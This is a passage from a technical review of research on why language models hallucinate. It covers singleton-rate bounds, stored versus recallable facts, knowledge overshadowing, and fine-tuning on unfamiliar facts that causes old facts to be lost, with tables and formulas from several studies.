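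These results limit where we can assume that almost all unseen statements are false. The assumption is still reasonable for a stranger's birthday, but not for materials, because chemistry makes some new formulas far more likely than others. In such fields, the singleton rate may indicate how often a calibrated model will generate unseen statements, but the share of those that are false depends on how well the model has learned the underlying structure.

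### Errors on facts in the training data

The false answers on training examples show that missing facts are only one source of error. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, in which every correct answer is in the training data. They trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a fact might link an album's title to the name of one of its tracks.

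Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers then gave the model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the training data. Because they asked only about facts from the training set, the missing mass and the statistical floor were both zero on this test.

With about 6.5 million facts, the largest model (1.61 billion parameters) still hallucinated on about 5 percent of them after the longest training. Models needed at least 20 passes through the training data to get close to their lowest error rate, but pretraining on ordinary text usually involves only one or a few. Hron and colleagues also found that reaching 5 percent required a model about ten times the compute-optimal size, which is the size earlier research recommended for getting the best performance from a given amount of computation.

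Always choosing the most likely token, instead of sampling at random, reduced the largest model's error rate from about 5 to about 1.5 percent. But it also made the model name fewer of the right answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper. With long training, the models eventually did worse on facts they had not seen, and no model's error rate on those facts fell below 50 percent.

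For a model of a given size, adding facts increased the error rate because there was more to memorise. Training on more text usually improves a model. Hron and colleagues suggest that ordinary text is different because it repeats many facts and contains patterns that make memorisation easier. Because of this difference, and because the models were small, the 5 percent error rate and the factor of ten are not reliable estimates for current systems.

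The study does show why the singleton rate cannot account for the whole hallucination rate. A model with limited capacity or training time also gets some of the facts in its data wrong, probably most often those it saw only once. A higher singleton rate can therefore increase hallucination in a way the theorem does not cover.

### Measuring the rate in a real corpus

None of these experiments measured the share of facts that appear only once in a real pretraining corpus, and the rates in the theoretical papers are only illustrations. Without a measured rate, nobody can say how much of a commercial model's error rate the bound accounts for.

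Word counts do not measure the share of facts that appear only once. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of large text collections, reports that "unique" single words make up about 1.1 percent of OpenWebText and 0.6 percent of the Pile. But an obituary can contain the only mention of someone's birthday and still consist entirely of common words, apart perhaps from the name.

Counting whole sentences has a different drawback, which is that it would tend to overstate the singleton rate. Infini-gram, a public search tool, counts how many times an exact sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses it on the pretraining data of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, notes that it misses copies that differ only in punctuation or line breaks. It would also miss a reworded statement of the same fact. If five pages state a birthday in five different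 ways, an exact search finds five sentences that each occur once, although the fact is not a singleton.

A better method would be to choose one type of fact, collect every statement of it in any wording, and link each statement to the right person. Entity linkers like the one Kandpal and colleagues used can do part of this work. But they miss some rare names, which are the most likely to belong to singletons, so this method could underestimate the singleton rate. Researchers would need to check a sample by hand to estimate both kinds of error.

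Even a perfect count can mislead if developers have removed duplicates. The earlier example had 100 birthday statements about 28 people and a singleton rate of 20 percent. Keeping only one statement per person would raise the singleton rate to 100 percent without changing the chance that the next obituary concerns someone new. Removing duplicates, like copying between web pages, means the examples are no longer independent samples.

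We also have no reason to expect a single rate for a whole corpus. Country capitals and private birthdays, for example, have very different singleton rates, and Kalai and Vempala provide a version of their result that covers several types of fact. A useful measurement would treat each type separately.

Researchers could test the predicted floor directly with an open model such as OLMo 2. They could measure the singleton rate for birthdays in its pretraining data, then ask the base model about people in proportion to how often they appear in that data. The calibration term δ in the 2025 theorem is easier to estimate than the 2024 measure of miscalibration. According to Kalai and colleagues, estimating δ only requires comparing the share of training examples to which the model gives a probability above the threshold with the same share among the model's own outputs.

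## Errors on facts the model has already stored

Hron and colleagues trained small models that got some facts wrong even though the training data contained them. A model may fail to store such a fact, or it may store the fact but fail to produce it when asked. Several researchers argue that failed retrieval causes many of current models' errors, often because a more common fact competes with the right one. If so, more training data would do little to prevent those errors.

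*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored ("empty shelves") from stored facts that it cannot recall ("lost keys"). For example, a model that fails to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may have stored nothing about the concert, or it may still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, but the remedy for missing facts is more data or a larger model, while facts the model cannot recall require better post-training or more computation when it answers.

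### Testing storage and recall separately

To tell the cases apart, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to weed out questions with more than one answer. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

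- Two encoding tasks supply the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model continues the unfinished sentence ("along with bassist ..."). In the other, it answers a question placed after the same text.
- Four recall questions leave the text out. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each pair with one wording close to Wikipedia's and one conversational wording.
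- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the recall questions with three wrong options.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI each answered every question eight times. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are correct, not counting abstentions and partly correct answers. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* a fact if it passes all four recall questions.

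The researchers tested recall with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. They tested encoding only without it, because thinking might let a model work out a fact that it had not stored. The table shows the results as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Neither encoded nor known |
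|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

(In up to 1 percent of cases, these models failed the encoding tasks but knew the fact with thinking.)

GPT-5 encoded 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent. Without thinking, GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 34 percent of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of such facts. Even with thinking, 72 percent of the facts that GPT-5.2 failed to recall were encoded, as were 87 percent of those that Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall.

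In the Gemma 3 family, larger models appear to be better at recalling the facts they have stored. Of the facts each model had encoded, the 1B model recalled 6 percent without thinking and the 27B model recalled 47 percent. Calderon and colleagues, who report these figures, conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them. Recall failures do make up a larger share of all facts in the 27B model than in the 1B model, but mainly because the 27B model has stored far more facts that it could fail to recall.

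### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of two questions is easier than passing all four, so the definitions would produce a gap even if every question were equally hard. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would encode 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66 percent (0.9⁴), which is close to GPT-5's result. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how many questions each definition requires the model to pass.

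The encoding tasks also test only one direction. The model has to name the bassist given the band, but never the band given the bassist. GPT-5 passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74 percent. In the original direction, which gives the fairest comparison, GPT-5 failed to recall 17 percent of its encoded facts, about half as many as under the full definition.

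Language models often learn a fact in one direction only, a failure known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models in their study stored the link in both directions, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the original direction, so these results don't show that the models stored the reversed link. For example, when asked which band a bassist played in, a model can take "Love and Money" from the options, recall that band's bassist and check whether he is the one in the question.

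Rewording made no significant difference to pass rates in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with Nishida and colleagues' finding that a change of name often changes whether an answer is right, because a rewording that helps with some facts and hurts with others can leave the average unchanged. Conversational phrasing is also a milder change than an unfamiliar name.

### Rare facts and the effect of thinking

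The most striking result concerns rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views with the fifth whose pages had the most. For Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Known without thinking, among encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Known with or without thinking, among encoded facts | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

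Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and knew without thinking, which is about 60 percent for the least-viewed pages and 84 percent for the most-viewed. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as common ones but recalled them no better, the share for the least-viewed pages would have risen only to 63 percent, so worse recall accounts for most of the difference.

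Kandpal and colleagues and others found that a model's accuracy rises with a fact's frequency. This can happen even when the model has stored nearly all the facts, because it recalls common ones more easily. In the three smallest Gemma models, however, the recall gap was not substantially larger than the encoding gap, so failure to store rare facts may still explain much of the rise in accuracy for small or older models. Page views are also only a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text.

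It is less certain why thinking helps. The facts need no chain of reasoning, so the researchers considered three explanations. Thinking might produce more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might bring up related details that help the model reach the stored fact. Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they used thinking, which more variety alone would not produce. The Gemma models, which were only told to reason step by step, mostly became less consistent.

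Thinking rescued less than 20 percent of the facts that models had not encoded, a much smaller share than for encoded facts. This difference is expected if thinking helps with retrieval. But inference could produce a similar difference, because a model that has stored one fact about a band has probably stored others from which it could work out the answer. The rescue figures also slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because they include facts that a model gained by thinking but do not subtract those it lost.

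### What the study implies for the singleton bound

An encoding test that supplies 100 words of context may let a model infer the answer from that context. The text about the band Love and Money names the city, the year and three other members, so a model that knows Glasgow musicians well could guess the bassist. The researchers had Gemini screen out guessable facts, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark was 99 percent instead of 50. That rules out occasional lucky answers but not reliable inference from the context. A useful control would be to test the models on similar paragraphs about events after their training ended. Guessing would hardly matter if a model completed 5 percent of these correctly, but the encoding figures would be much too high if it completed 40 percent.

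The choice of facts matters more, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that models were likely to have stored. The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article is a good place to find them, since developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data and other sites repeat its content. Few of these facts are likely to be singletons, and even fewer are likely to be missing from the data. The 95 to 98 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all facts that a frontier model has stored, and the share could be far lower for the birthdays of private individuals.

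The study also does not contradict Kalai and Vempala's bound, which is close to zero when almost all the facts are in the training data. But it does show that missing facts explain few of the errors that frontier models make on well-documented subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only 13 percent of the facts it did not know, so at most that share could have been absent from its training data.

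The incentive account is also compatible with these results, since failed retrieval doesn't explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining. The prompts asked only for a concise answer, and the models rarely declined to answer.

### Competition from commoner facts

A model might fail to retrieve a stored fact because it retrieves a different one instead. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. In their view, "North Korea" overshadowed the word "singer" in the prompt.

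They tested this idea by pretraining models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Statements came in two groups that shared most of their wording but differed in a few distinctive tokens and in the answer. The common group outnumbered the rare group by a ratio P, which ranged from 2 to 100. The researchers then prompted each model with the wording of a rare statement and checked whether it gave the common group's answer. They divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model correctly recalled common statements, to get a relative hallucination rate R. It followed a logarithmic law:

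$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. The law implies that raising the ratio from 2 to 10 increases the hallucination rate as much as raising it from 10 to 50, since both multiply the ratio by five. The law can hold only over a limited range, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

R also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's relative length, which is its total length divided by the length of its distinctive part. Zhang and colleagues count seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", and only "singer" is distinctive, so the relative length is 7. Longer shared wording makes the model's answer less likely to reflect the word that should change it.

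Every statement in the experiment was in the training data, so the missing mass cannot explain these errors. Unlike an account based on a fact's own frequency, the law also predicts that a model might get a fact wrong even if it appeared fifty times in training, because a similar fact appeared five thousand times.

Larger models trained on random text showed more overshadowing. This is harder to reconcile with results from models trained on real text, where the larger BLOOM and Gemma models did better, and BLOOM's improvement extended to rare facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their data more and so absorb rare patterns into common ones. But the distinctive tokens in random text have no meaning that a larger model could learn to use, so the effect of size may not carry over to ordinary language. The researchers also report overshadowing in OLMo and in models they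 fine-tuned on invented facts.

### Associations that override the question

A model can also have stored each relevant fact and still choose the wrong answer when it has to combine them. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add a fact that rules one out. In their example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model may pick Einstein because it associates him with relativity so strongly that the "not" doesn't change its answer.

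Given only the two names to choose from, models erred on 2.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro with little thinking) to 37.2 percent (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning) of questions. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst erred on 3.4 percent. The models could evidently follow the logic of the question when given the facts.

Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both questions correctly in 61 percent of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist. Across all eight configurations, the figure ranged from 36 to 80 percent. Missing knowledge still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2, with high thinking, erred 6 percent of the time when it answered both factual questions correctly and 37 percent of the time when it did not. Lucky guesses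 on the factual questions would also make a model seem to know more than it did.

Every configuration erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, as measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, so fame alone does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues think the cause is a strong association between a person and a particular award, institution or field. They did not count these associations in any training data, so their results are consistent with competition but don't show that frequency causes it.

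Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tried to fill that gap with an experiment on 100 fictional people. The team overlaps with Hu's, so the two papers are not independent. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Arrange the people in 50 pairs, each with a right answer and a wrong one. Call one pair Ann (right) and Ben (wrong).
2. Write 40 training sentences about each person. Two of Ann's sentences link her to institution B, and between 2 and 28 link her to institution F. For Ben, the two institutions swap places. Neutral facts fill the remaining sentences.
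3. Train the last four layers of an existing model on these 4,000 sentences, starting again from the same model for each level of exposure.
4. Give the model biographies of both people and a question that only Ann fits. Both biographies mention the same institution, either B or F, so the institution is no help in choosing between them.
5. Measure how strongly the model favours Ben's name over Ann's when the shared institution is B, and subtract the same measure when it is F.

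A positive result means that the institution that training linked to Ben pulls the answer towards him. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Model | 2 sentences | 15 sentences | 28 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

The pull toward the wrong name grew with exposure in all nine runs. Because only exposure changed, this is good evidence that the frequency of an association can cause a model to favour an answer that the prompt does not support. The effect varies greatly in size. The values are differences in log probability per token, so a value of 0.564 means that the wrong name's probability relative to the right one rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each token, while a value of 0.064 means a rise of only 7 percent.

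Tong and colleagues call this a pretraining frequency experiment, but they adjusted part of an already trained model rather than pretraining one. They also report shifts in preference, not how many answers became wrong. Because the biographies were in the prompt, the experiment shows that training can bias how a model uses information it is given, but it does not test whether the same competition blocks recall from memory.

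Their other results suggest that competition explains only some kinds of error. When they sorted errors by apparent cause, distracting associations accounted for 57 percent of errors on questions about scientists for which the model demonstrably had the facts. On TriviaQA, distracting associations accounted for 11 percent of errors, missing knowledge for 37 percent, and wrong knowledge for 48 percent. The sorting rules differed between tests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The paper's main model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much smaller than the frontier models that encoded nearly all the facts in Calderon's study.

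### Tracing errors to the training text

Searching a corpus can show directly whether a correct fact was available to the model. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced some of the false statements to training data. It sorted errors by whether the corpus contained the correct fact, contained the false one or a statement taken out of context, or contained neither.

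When models made false claims about where US senators went to college, the C4 corpus commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the correct answer. This fits the view that many errors do not come from missing data, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Most of the models were from the Llama family, whose training data are not public, so the researchers searched C4 instead. The questions also asked for a senator who had represented a given state and attended a given college, when no such senator existed. A model that began with "yes" then had to name someone, and may have invented a college to fit its first answer even if it could recall the real one.

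Ravichander and colleagues searched corpora for software package names that models had made up, and found between 38 and 72 percent of them. Some were local files in someone's project, some were packages no longer in use, and others were functions inside another package. In these cases the model reproduced real text in the wrong setting, so neither a missing fact nor a failed retrieval describes the error well.

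Models have described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The names in each pair rarely appeared in the same document, so the corpus gave little basis for these meetings. But a model with both people's dates could have worked out that they never met, so its mistake need not come from a missing fact.

Finding the correct fact in a corpus shows that it was available, but the model may still not have stored it. The senator errors could therefore be storage failures, and only a test such as Calderon's could show whether the models had encoded the right college.

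### Separating missing facts from unreachable ones

The obvious next step is to combine the two methods by running the encoding and recall tests on an open model such as OLMo 2, using facts that researchers have counted in its training corpus. Researchers would need to include facts that appear zero times, once, a few times and hundreds of times, and to search for reworded statements as well as exact copies.

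Facts with a count of zero, which never appear in the corpus, would show how often the model can pass the encoding tasks by guessing from the supplied text. If it passed no more often on singletons, which appear once, it would not have stored them. If it passed much more often on singletons but still failed the recall questions, they would be stored but hard to retrieve. The share of errors that fall on facts with a count of zero would show how much missing data contributes, provided that the questions reflect how often each kind of fact comes up in the corpus.

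Testing for competition also requires comparing facts that appear equally often but have rivals of different frequency. Suppose the corpus states two people's birthplaces twenty times each, but links the first person to another city ten times and the second to another city a thousand times. If competition matters, the model should pass the encoding tasks about equally often for both people but name the wrong city more often for the second.

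Researchers should also compare the base model with its post-trained version. The commercial models in Calderon's study had all been post-trained, which may have made some stored facts harder to retrieve.

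## Does fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts cause hallucination?

Some example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contain facts that the base model cannot produce. In a 2023 talk, the researcher John Schulman suggested that such examples might encourage hallucination because they train the model to state things it does not know. Later experiments show that unfamiliar examples can do harm, but partly of a different kind, since a model that learns new facts in SFT may start to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

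### Four categories of knowledge

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short factual questions from the EntityQuestions dataset.

To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the likeliest token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

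| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
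| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A fact counts as "unknown" if the model can't produce it, even if its training data contained it. Some unknown facts may be stored in the model but not recalled, like those that Calderon and colleagues found in commercial models. Fine-tuning rarely helped models recall such facts, though. When Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on different categories, none answered more than 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly.

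### Accuracy falls as the model learns unknown facts

Each training set had 6,142 examples, and only the share of unknown ones varied. The test questions were about different people and places from those in the training sets. Gekhman and colleagues trained each model for 50 passes over its training set, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They also recorded its test accuracy at the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes. Ending training at that point is called early stopping.

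Accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown examples, but those sets also contained fewer known examples, so either difference could have been the cause. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, but after 50 passes over the training data, the models trained without unknown examples were more accurate, and the gap grew with the number of examples deleted.

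The reason is that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. A simple linear model describes how accuracy changed from then on:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N terms are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes, also a drop of 4.2 points.

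The linear model accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). This is weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent, because Gekhman and colleagues measured the same models after every training pass, and successive measurements of one model are bound to be similar. The runs without unknown examples are better evidence of a causal effect.

The effect was largest when the training set contained nothing but unknown examples. The table compares accuracy at the early stopping point with accuracy after 50 passes:

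| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The overall figures understate the damage to well-known facts, because a third of the test questions are ones the model could not answer even before fine-tuning. After 50 passes on unknown examples, the model got 44 percent of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy, apparently because it trained the model to answer questions about facts it recalled less reliably.

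Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. This is reasonable in their setting because the models answered every question, so a wrong answer replaced each correct one they lost. Questions about unknown facts stay wrong whatever the training set, so differences in accuracy come mostly from facts the models already knew. But accuracy cannot distinguish between known facts that a model has lost and those it merely fails to recall, and Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations.

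Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Training on unfamiliar facts about where a place is located could reduce accuracy on who founded a company. The coefficients for these questions were smaller, at +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers without a basis in its knowledge. Later experiments suggest a different cause for much of this effect.

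### Learning new facts without losing old ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B and found the same effect, which shows that it isn't peculiar to PaLM 2-S. The replication isn't fully independent, since Gekhman worked on both studies.

The training set contained 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 unknown facts. The researchers tested each model on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5-1.5B peaked at 93 percent within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96 percent. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy losses on MaybeKnown facts were larger, at 18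 to 21 points across the three models.

Filtering out unknown examples prevents this loss, but it also stops the model from learning the new facts, which may be the purpose of the fine-tuning. Filtering can also lower accuracy on facts the model knows weakly. Qwen 2.5-1.5B answered 4 to 5 percent of WeaklyKnown questions correctly after training on HighlyKnown facts alone, compared with about 14 percent after training on the full mixture.

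Kaplan and colleagues tested a method called self-distillation that avoids this second problem:

1. Fine-tune the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and do not train it further.
3. Continue training the original model on known and unknown facts, with an added penalty when its next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's.

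The quantity that training minimises is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

where the first term is the usual next-token loss, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. The model still learned 93 percent of the unknown facts, against 95 percent with ordinary SFT.

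The penalty worked equally well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. With 76 random tokens, it had no effect. Penalties on changes to the model's parameters helped much less, recovering at most 5 of the 15 points. The original penalty apparently protects old facts by preserving the relative probabilities that the model earlier assigned to plausible answers.

### Three possible causes

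Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss:

- *Copied answering behaviour.* Every example gives an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. This is close to Schulman's suggestion. It predicts similar damage from any set of unknown facts of the same size.
- *Limited capacity.* The model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
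- *Interference.* The model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning a fact about one name disturbs what it has stored about names that resemble it.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned every invented fact in both cases. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4.

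This is strong evidence against limited capacity as an explanation, since the model stored a million new facts with little loss. It also counts against any explanation based only on the number of unknown examples. Both sets were the same size, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference, as it might in the comparisons that simply removed unknown examples.

Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate cases by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost after learning 10,000 facts of each kind:

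| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with a model of memory in which each subject's representation points to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, and the push is proportional to the similarity between the two representations. After M new facts, the chance of losing an old one depends on the accumulated overlap

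$$S = M\,\overline{\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the similarity between a new name and the old one, and the bar denotes an average over the new names. A fact that the model strongly prefers to its alternatives can withstand a larger S.

This formula predicts the right order for the four kinds of name, but with the similarities in the table it doesn't correctly account for the number of facts. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000, because a squared similarity is at most 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting with the identifiers, yet the model lost about 4 points with them and 10 with the name-like places. The measured similarities may include a component that all representations share and that causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their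 account as qualitative, and the experiments support interference better than they support this formula.

One version of the copying explanation is also consistent with the evidence. A model might learn to answer without knowledge only when a question resembles the unfamiliar ones in its training set. Random identifiers don't resemble real place names, so this habit would not spread to questions about Milan. This version is harder to distinguish from interference, because both predict more damage when the new names look familiar.

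### Guessing about facts the model never knew

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its fine-tuning set gave for unfamiliar examples. If those answers were confident statements, the model should make confident statements when it lacks a fact, and if they were abstentions, it should abstain.

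This is compatible with the evidence against copied behaviour because the two studies concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues studied why a model stopped giving the right answers about facts it had known, while Kang and colleagues studied how a model responds to questions it could never answer. A model can lose old facts through interference and also copy its training examples when it has to guess. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model could produce at least some of the time before fine-tuning, so their results provide no evidence about guesses on facts it never knew.

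Gekhman and colleagues ran an experiment that fits Kang's finding. They took the training set that was half unknown and replaced the answers to all the unknown examples with "I don't know". The table gives the results as percentages of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracy and response rates:

| Answers to unknown examples | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
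| Original facts | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Original facts | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Changing the labels removed more than 60 percent of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, because the model sometimes abstained when it could have answered correctly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of copying, because the new labels should also reduce interference. A model that learns to say "I don't know" about Benedict no longer has to learn where Benedict is.

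Unwarranted confidence can also arise before any fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. A model with no information about a person should spread its probability over possible birthplaces according to how common each one is. The models did this early in training, but once they began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about people they had not seen. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those they had seen, so their confidence partly reflected what they knew.

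This result doesn't contradict the pretraining account's claim that base models are calibrated, which concerns only text from the same source as the training data. Here, that source never mentioned the strangers. The result does suggest that confident guessing need not come from SFT, since a model may already guess confidently before it.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned these models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing original biographies into the new data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause this collapse.

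The timing differs from that in Gekhman's experiments, where PaLM 2-S, fine-tuned only on unknown facts, still answered 96 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the early stopping point. Early stopping would not have protected Zucchet's models. They had only about 44 million parameters and had been trained only on the biographies, so the facts they had learned may have been easier to disrupt. But we do not know why early stopping would work in one case and not the other.

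### Kinds of fact and wording

The experiments above mix many kinds of fact. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated them by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, which made their details known facts. They then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about half of this group and kept the other half for testing.

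In each of four further runs, the researchers replaced the known examples of one kind of fact, such as birth years, with examples about the remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never seen. Averaged over the four runs, accuracy on that kind of fact fell from 54 to 25 percent. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by only about 1.5 points, and accuracy on real-world questions fell from 20 to 16 percent. When Dang and colleagues repeated the test with real facts, accuracy fell by an average of 37 percent on the affected kind, 3 percent on the others and 7 percent on a broader set of questions.

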